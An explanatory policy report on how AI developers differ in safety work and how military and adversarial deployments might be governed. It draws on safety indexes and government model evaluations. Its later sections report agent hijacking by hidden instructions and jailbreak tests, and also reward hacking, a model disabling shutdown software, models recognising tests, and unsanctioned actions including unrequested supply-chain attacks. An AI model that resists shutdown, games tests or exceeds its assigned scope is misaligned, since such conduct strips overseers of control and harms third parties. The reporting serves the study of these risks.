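# Unequal safety effort among AI developers, and how military and adversarial AI deployments could be governed

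## What counts as safety work, and who might leave it out?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) differ widely in how much they do to keep their systems from causing harm. Some companies test new models for dangerous abilities, train them to decline certain requests and watch for abuse once customers have access. Others publish a model for anyone to download and so give up control of it. Armed forces now use commercial models too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, found that groups associated with states use AI tools in cyber operations. Most of these systems are general-purpose models, which can write text and computer code and interpret images, and which users adapt to many tasks.

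Safety work is everything people do to keep an AI system from causing unintended or prohibited harm. The definition is limited to these harms because some military systems are weapons, which are meant to do damage. Safety work on a weapon aims to prevent strikes on the wrong target, strikes that nobody ordered, and uses that the law forbids.

### The layers of safety work

Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers and legitimate operators intend, including when it is under pressure or unobserved. Bengio and colleagues define it more loosely, as a tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, without specifying whose. The main method is to have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers like those they rated highly. Ratings are an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and models trained this way sometimes flatter their users. Testing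 for alignment has also become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it appears.

A safeguard is a measure that stops people from misusing a model, such as a trained refusal, a filter on inputs or outputs, or a check on who holds an account. Lacking safeguards is a different fault from misalignment. A model that deletes files its operator wanted to keep is misaligned, while a model that helps a stranger make a nerve agent may be doing exactly what its user wants but lacks a safeguard. Developers report a falling success rate between May 2024 and August 2025 for one common attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, but Bengio and colleagues still call the rate relatively high.

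Suppliers can also set usage restrictions, which limit what a customer may do with a model. These may be written into the contract, trained into the model, or both. The terms are used loosely. In its dispute with the Pentagon over two such restrictions, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called them "safeguards".

Test and evaluation is the military's formal process for checking that a system works as required, before and after it enters service. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the Pentagon requires weapons with autonomous functions to have their hardware and software tested under realistic operational conditions. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that this process should go beyond general "alignment". He proposes scoring a model's accuracy under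 the conditions of a particular mission and approving it for that mission only. He has a point, since a model can be polite, honest and obedient and still misread a radar image.

Security protects a system against tampering and theft, and monitoring means inspecting it while it runs. Security also varies among developers. Bengio and colleagues report that some have committed to protecting their models against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

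No single layer is reliable, so engineers stack them, hoping one will catch what another misses. A customer, however, may want some layers and not others. In a January 2026 memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In June President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It directs agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit the government's use of their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). But the memorandum also demands AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous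 testing throughout, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to government agencies.

These demands are consistent. A military may want both fewer refusals and more alignment, provided that alignment means obedience to its own operators. An officer carrying out a lawful order would see a refusal as an obstacle and a model that silently drops half the order as a danger. But a model built to this specification has no safeguard of its own against carrying out an unlawful order. The memorandum leaves that safeguard to people. According to Carahsoft's summary, commanders and agency heads remain responsible at every level.

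### Who builds and operates AI systems

Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Many have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that issued or updated one in 2025. Commitments typically take an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices build a biological weapon, the company will add security, access controls and live monitoring. Practice varies a good deal even within this group. None of the twelve frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate lists military targeting as a covered risk. They usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. A company could therefore follow its framework fully and still supply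 a model for military targeting without having tested it for that use.

Smaller or later developers often build on a model that someone else trained. They inherit its flaws, including any weakness to attacks that bypass its safeguards, and they may have neither the staff nor the access to find those flaws.

State-linked developers are those that a government or its armed forces own, direct or contract with on a substantial scale. The category has no sharp boundary, because a frontier developer may be becoming state-linked. PBS's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* reported that four American AI companies held Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each by early 2026.

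Armed forces and their contractors also build AI systems themselves. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous and robotic capabilities across the US military. Such bodies can also do safety work. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September. They treat AI-written code as unverified, require human approval before it changes any security- or safety-critical function, and require teams to record which models they used. These rules are safety work, even though they are ordinary engineering discipline and don't mention refusals or values.

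The remaining group is operators who alter published models. They may be hobbyists, criminals, researchers or a defence ministry. If the operator is hostile to those who would regulate the system, as a rival military or a team of state-linked hackers would be, the deployment is adversarial.

A developer can fail to do safety work, an operator can remove it, and a customer can negotiate part of it out of a contract. Each layer of safety work also requires the developer to give up some money, time or performance, a tradeoff that some researchers call the alignment tax. Filters, for example, use extra computing power on every request.

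### Open weights and distillation

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine the model's output for any input. Most companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models. A model has open weights when its developer publishes its weights for download, so that anyone can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

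Open weights let researchers study a model, let poorer countries adapt it to their own languages and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But Bengio and colleagues describe two ways that they weaken safety work. First, users can undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, so that it answers what its developer taught it to decline. Developers can make this harder by removing dangerous material from the data before training. In one line of research, such filtering prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful knowledge. Second, developers cannot recall a model once they release it. A hosting site can delete the model from its pages but not the copies people have already made, and a developer who finds a fault can publish a repaired version but cannot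 be sure that anybody will install it.

Bengio and colleagues put open models less than a year behind the best closed models in early 2026, so a serious military could find them useful.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. Someone sends many questions to a stronger "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The student can learn only what those answers contain. If the copier collects answers about chemistry and programming but leaves out every refusal, the student gets no training in refusing. The teacher's filters, account checks and monitoring do not carry over either, because they were never part of the answers.

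### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that informs a human decision, such as the choice of a target, without carrying it out. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The definition includes weapons that a human supervises and could stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen.

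The Congressional Research Service notes that states have no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons. The American categories depend on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is, so old machines can qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. It also describes the Altius drone, made by the American contractor Anduril, which can reportedly fly a whole mission alone, but as a matter of policy a human makes the final decision to strike. The categories come from the January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days to review and update that text.

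General-purpose models fit these categories badly. Suppose a language model reads surveillance reports and ranks twenty buildings as possible targets, and an officer approves the first five in a minute. This is officially decision support, but the model may have done most of the choosing, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny (automation bias). Just Security warns that it is unclear where systems that plan operations and advise commanders would fall in the Pentagon's scheme.

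The ambiguity also affects suppliers' promises. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the former Department of Defense), published by OpenAI in 2026, argues that the company's models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud and such a weapon would need the model on board. This argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it has little bearing on a model that ranks targets from a data centre.

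### One model in four deployments

The example in the table is illustrative. It follows an invented model, whose developer has done thorough safety work, into four settings.

| Deployment | Safety work that remains | Who can observe the model | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hosted public service | All layers: alignment training, refusals, filters, account checks, usage policy, security, monitoring | The developer | The developer, for all users at once |
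| (b) Instance on a classified military network | Alignment training; refusals, filters and usage limits as far as the contract keeps them; the military's own testing and security | The military; the developer only if the contract gives it access | The military; the developer only through changes that the military permits |
| (c) Open weights on a defence ministry's own computers | Whatever training the ministry leaves intact, plus any testing, filters and security it adds | The ministry | The ministry; the developer can offer a new version but cannot recall the old one |
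| (d) Distilled copy | Habits that the copy absorbed from the original's answers, plus whatever its maker adds | The copy's maker and operators; the original developer may have seen only the questions used for copying | The copy's maker, while it keeps the weights to itself |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe different levels of supplier control on classified networks. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it would run and update its own safety software on them, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), and would keep security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it has no visibility into its deployed model and no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon can test models beforehand, according to Axios' report *Anthropic* (2026). Each company had an interest in its account, since OpenAI was defending a new contract and Anthropic was contesting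 the government's claim that it was a supply-chain risk. Both accounts may be accurate but describe different arrangements. The June memorandum is closer to Anthropic's account because, in Carahsoft's summary, no vendor may disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval. That rule could cover an update to a company's filter.

When the ministry uses downloaded weights, the developer is no longer involved. The ministry might test the model more strictly than the developer did, or not test it at all, and an outsider could not tell which. Verification (checking that a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word) would have to start from nothing. Outsiders may not even know that the distilled copy exists. Theft of a closed model's weights would create a similar situation with a stronger model, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed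 case as of December 2025.

Governments, suppliers and rival states therefore face two questions. The first is how unequal safety work is among developers and among the armed forces that use their models. The second is what could still govern the deployment of a system that someone has built or altered without that work.

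## How much do developers differ in the safety work they do and disclose?

Outside groups have tried to measure how much safety work differs among commercial developers. The broadest attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chiefly AI. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, has made a narrower, more detailed assessment of companies' published safety frameworks. Both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but give even these two poor or middling marks.

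### Nine companies graded

The fourth edition of the index, Summer 2026, came out in July. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, test results and press reports, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. They sorted the material under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside specialists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded the companies in the domains closest to their expertise. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, a C is worth 2.0, and anything below 0.7 is an F.

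| Company | Score | Grade | Grade, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
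| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The highest and lowest scores are 2.33 points apart, more than half the scale. The largest gap between consecutive companies is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind in third place and Meta in fourth. Smaller differences deserve little weight because the scores are averages of a few people's judgments. For example, OpenAI scored 0.02 points below a C+ (the report's text lists a C+, but its scorecard lists a C), and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 points apart.

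The three failing grades went to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. In December 2025, The Independent reported that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades, but two of them now rank above xAI and Mistral. Nationality still matters somewhat, since the top four companies are all American and the three Chinese ones are all in the bottom five.

The gap is widest in governance and accountability, where grades run from a B to an F. This domain covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of employees who raise concerns. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, while Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed partial arrangements. Having a policy did not always earn a good grade, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

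Companies also differ in how they assess risk. The top three document tests for dangerous abilities, run them on versions of their models that don't refuse requests, bring in outside testers and pay people who find flaws. Four companies offered almost nothing to assess, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's work, which included no data on whether its models could automate AI research. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares people working with and without the model to measure how much it adds to their ability to do harm. Almost no company had an independent party review its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used the model broadly before outside testing finished.

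In information sharing, only Anthropic publishes both a specification of how its model should behave and its system prompts, which are the standing instructions a product gives its model. OpenAI publishes a specification, xAI publishes some of its prompts, and the other six companies publish neither. OpenAI received a B- but told the institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

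Scores differ least in existential safety, meaning preparation for future systems that might match or exceed human abilities and escape control, where no developer scored above a D+. Developers seem to differ most in steps a company can simply decide to take, such as publishing a policy or hiring an outside tester, and least in technical problems that nobody has solved. The current-harms domain combines benchmark results with lawsuits, scandals and military contracts, and its ranking differs from the usual one. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher there than Meta, which lost ground over children's safety and a $375 million jury finding.

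Since December, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth in the index and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta published a fuller safety framework in April 2026 and tested its models more. Reviewers criticised xAI because its Grok model had produced sexual images of people, including minors, and because they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI also did not answer the survey, for the first time since the index's first edition, so its fall may partly reflect the missing response.

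Scores have been steadier over a full year. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.64, almost the same as its present score. Since then, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai have each gained about a quarter of a point, and xAI has lost more than half a point. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F, although its latest score is slightly higher than it was a year ago. The institute has also added indicators and a reviewer, which makes small changes hard to interpret.

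### What companies promise on paper

A safety framework is the closest thing to a formal promise that most developers make. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in older dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them against a stated limit, reducing them, and governing the process. A criterion that the framework never mentions scores 0%, and an exemplary treatment scores 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

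Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, followed with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI and NVIDIA 16% each. Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%) scored lowest. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately set high criteria, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it does a third of what it should. They also calculated a more telling figure, the "peer ceiling", which is the score a company would get if it copied the highest-scoring company on each criterion. The peer ceiling is 54% (the paper's abstract gives 51%), about three times the median score.

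Developers have the most room to improve by copying one another in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median score is 20%. Only Anthropic documents a post resembling an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. Banks routinely have both an executive risk officer and internal audit. Other weaknesses are industry-wide. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on plans to find dangers they have not already listed.

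These scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises in them. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, yet released Grok 4 without a model card, the report that normally contains them. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded these thresholds in cyber tests, and xAI left them out of the final version.

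SaferAI's scores and the institute's grades for safety frameworks rank the same companies in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind change places. This agreement is weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and its own reviewers did only the grading. How high a company's mark is also depends heavily on the standard used, since the institute gave Anthropic a B- and SaferAI gave it 34%.

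Some of this information is out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The 34% rating applies to Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced with one that weakens its pledge to pause development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges.

### Who kept the Seoul pledge

Most of these frameworks stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that leading developers signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks, each setting thresholds at which such risks would be "intolerable" unless the company had adequately reduced them.

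The twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored are those that published. They name six other signatories that had not:

- 01.AI
- Inflection AI
- MiniMax
- Mistral
- the Technology Innovation Institute
- Zhipu AI, now Z.ai

According to the Future of Life Institute, four of the nine companies in its index had no published framework of their own in June 2026: Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Mistral and Z.ai had signed the summit commitments two years earlier, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek never did. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have signed a separate set of AI security commitments, though one reviewer dismissed such signatures as "generic".

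Publishing a safety policy demands little of a developer, and the policies differ in scope. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies emphasise risks in particular fields of use and don't focus solely on catastrophe. Carrying out a policy is harder, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) describes implementation as mixed. In the institute's tally, Anthropic and Meta have substantially implemented their frameworks, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still implementing theirs. Anthropic's entry is based on its own survey answer, which nobody outside the company has checked.

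### How far to trust the grades

The grades depend heavily on disclosure, so a company that works carefully but publishes little will look worse than it is. The Future of Life Institute says it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and must take official company reports as true. It does not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

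Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were the only four of the nine companies that did not answer the survey, and they ranked lowest. Not answering may have lowered their grades, particularly since answering the survey is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Another possibility is that companies that do little safety work have little to report. Z.ai answered the survey and still scored only a hundredth of a point above Alibaba Cloud, which suggests that not answering is not the main explanation for the low grades.

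Reviewers also decided how much each indicator counted within a domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how the ranking would change under other weights. This discretion can lead to uneven treatment, as with the new indicator on military use. All nine companies either supply armed forces or face claims that they do, some of which the companies deny. Yet reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, even though Anthropic had set limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. SaferAI's method is easier to check because SaferAI published its weights and its reasoning for all 780 individual scores.

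The institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the institute's president blamed the poor results of December 2025 on a lack of regulation, and in its 2026 report the institute urges companies to honour their promises to pause. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's has signed it. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that advocates AI regulation. Mistral's leaders think that talk of extreme risk is overblown, and a company with that view will do badly on existential safety however well it protects its users' privacy.

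A different sponsor might well have produced milder grades and changed some rankings in the lower half. It probably would not have reversed the main division, because much of that rests on facts anyone can check, such as whether a company has published a framework. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly treats the index as a measure of how a supplier governs itself more than of how safely any one of its products behaves.

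The Future of Life Institute has replies to some of these objections. It applies the same search rules to every company, publishes both the companies' survey answers and the evidence reviewers saw, and says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Reviewers grade against fixed standards, so one company's improvement does not lower another's grade.

The institute's most substantial reply concerns how it compares American and Chinese companies. American companies often make voluntary public promises, whereas Chinese companies answer mainly to regulators, so counting published promises would favour the Americans. The institute suggests that this difference may partly explain why voluntary commitments are scarce in China. It gives reviewers a guide to Chinese rules in the relevant domains, including voluntary standards that regulators in practice treat as benchmarks. This only partly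 corrects the imbalance, because one indicator still measures whether companies have reported to a G7 scheme, and the Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country.

Reviewers also gave only limited credit for obeying the law. They said the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership, and they described leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity". That is a fair criticism of a company's character, but compulsory safety work should count the same as voluntary work when judging how safe its systems are. The distinction may matter little here, since the institute, in its guide, finds no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the most severe risks.

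### Developers without a grade

Both groups leave out most of the world's AI developers. The institute starts from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and looks for companies with the most capable models on release, adding at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. SaferAI scored companies that had kept the Seoul pledge. Military laboratories meet neither group's criteria, nor do defence contractors whose software never appears on a public leaderboard. Most small developers are missing too, including those that adapt other companies' open models. Neither ranking supports any conclusion about these developers' safety work.

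The index grades nine companies and their public models. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI agreed in December 2025 to a long-term partnership to supply the Pentagon with models adapted for classified work. The institute's evidence on xAI's technical disclosure is about the public model Grok 4.1, not the adapted models.

Mistral ranks last in the index and gets 10–15% of its revenue from defence. It has contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg, and for Singapore it is developing models that run on the military's own premises, cut off from the internet. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in May 2026 that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business" and argued that a defence ministry has far more legitimacy than a supplier to make them. That arrangement leaves much of the safety work to the ministries, and neither the institute nor SaferAI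 examines what they do.

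## Do the models themselves behave differently?

Published frameworks show what companies promise, so testers also examine how the models behave. Some tests assess safeguards by checking whether a model refuses harmful requests. Others assess something closer to alignment by checking whether it keeps to its instructions when nobody is trying to misuse it. American and Chinese models differ much more clearly on the refusal tests than on the alignment tests.

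### DeepSeek in 2025

The US government does much of this testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) and one from Anthropic (Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

CAISI gave the models openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model answer requests its developer trained it to decline. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

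CAISI also tested how well agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks, resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. It calls this attack agent hijacking. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details.

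Hijacking probably matters more to an army than refusals do, because an agent that sorts intelligence will read a lot of material the enemy wrote.

### Did the gap close?

CAISI has since tested newer Chinese models, but it has not repeated the whole DeepSeek study. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it published results only on capability and cost. The best evidence on safeguards is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which compares that open-weight model with American models and with two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

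For the hijacking tests, CAISI ran each model as an office assistant in a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It took 31 publicly known attacks, picked the ones that worked best against each model in trial scenarios, and measured how often they succeeded in new scenarios. An automated system then developed new attacks tailored to each model. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 also withstood more rounds of tailored attack than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models.

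GLM-5.2's results on misuse were mixed. CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them even when testers used a public jailbreak. Jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

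The exploit result is the hardest to judge, because defenders also write exploits to find out which flaws in their own systems are dangerous, and a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them. The biology result is a clearer sign of weaker safeguards, although CAISI measured whether the models complied and how detailed their answers were, not whether the answers were correct.

Later in July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a joint test of a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 was less capable than the strongest American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for those models,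 and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment covered only cyber capabilities, not hijacking or biology.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August after delaying it by two weeks for extra safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, still found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it set. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that simple attacks usually got past the model's safeguards in simulated tests and that the same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting access to models with strong cyber abilities, so its result needs confirmation from someone else, though Irregular's finding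 is consistent with it.

The gap has therefore narrowed in places but has not closed. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resists hijacking far better than DeepSeek's model did in 2025, and it refuses most openly malicious requests. This doesn't show that DeepSeek has improved, because CAISI's 94% figure and its GLM-5.2 results come from different companies' models and different tests, and GLM-5.2 probably resisted hijacking better than DeepSeek V4 did.

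### A full product against a bare model

CAISI's 2026 comparison tested the American and Chinese models' safeguards under different conditions. It accessed the American models through their developers' cloud services, with the developers' filters on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own hosted services might give different results.

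This comparison is an unfair measure of how well Z.ai trains its models, because some of the American advantage may come from filters that sit outside the model. But it is the right comparison for judging the risk from a hostile military or a criminal group, which can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. CAISI did not attempt the retraining, so it treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

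The asymmetry also makes the gap hard to explain. In the 2026 safeguard tests, every American model was closed and came from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies with the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, while every Chinese model had open weights. The difference in results could reflect the country, the form of release or the care each company took. xAI and Mistral both have worse grades than Z.ai, so running the same tests on Grok or an open Mistral model would help separate these explanations.

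### The examiner's interests

CAISI works for a government that openly regards China as an adversary. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Besides testing for hijacking and jailbreaks, the study counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Censorship is a defect, but it has little to do with whether an agent will run malware. Several of CAISI's tests are private, so outsiders cannot rerun them.

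The results are still worth taking seriously, partly because CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese companies. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best. It also reported that public hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2, which a body writing propaganda would probably have left out. For V4 Pro, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which makes it harder to choose tests by their results.

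UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 performs similarly to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, as CAISI did. This finding is only partly independent, because Britain is an American ally, but British officials have less reason to promote American products. However, the two agree only on capability, and CAISI is still the only source for its biology comparison.

### Conduct when nobody is attacking

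Refusal rates say little about alignment. To measure that, testers give a model a legitimate task and watch how it goes about it.

Many of these tests look for reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task without doing what its designers intended. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, recalls an early example from 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and measured its success in points. The agent beat human scores by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same three targets, without finishing the race. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville argues that the way companies now train models makes such behaviour hard to avoid in any country.

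CAISI compared models directly by searching transcripts of their attempts at 40 cybersecurity puzzles for cases where they had looked up the answer online. It found three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3, and none for the four Anthropic models, two DeepSeek models and one Alibaba model it reviewed. The Chinese models behaved better than GPT-5 and o3 on this measure, but four cases are too few to rank anyone. The number of attempts also varied between models, and all of the models date from 2025 or earlier. A weaker model might also fail to cheat only because it isn't capable enough to come up with the idea of searching for the answer.

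Tests of newer Chinese models have found many cases of misconduct. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that closed models relied on memorised code too. In September, Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models.

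Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran the most detailed recent test of a Chinese model. It ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the company's public service, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when it was warned that it was about to be shut down. The rate fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

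The difference suggests that the model was mostly working to finish its task and would usually allow a shutdown if told to. That is better than resisting shutdown regardless of orders, but an operator cannot write down every limit in advance. Explicit orders did not always work either. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it. Fangcun did find this version safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail.

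Models' growing ability to recognise tests weakens all of these results. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never showing this awareness to nearly matching American ones. The finding comes from the lab Neo Research, and *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models involved. Fangcun also warned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

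A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that Chinese models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is plausible, but awareness of testing is at least as common in American models, which is a reason to distrust good evaluation results for models from either country.

### Unsanctioned actions by leading models

UK AISI has found that models from leading developers also act outside the scope they are given. In one set of 122 test runs, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 runs, or about one run in twelve.

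A second finding concerns supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software the real target depends on. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody asked for, against targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

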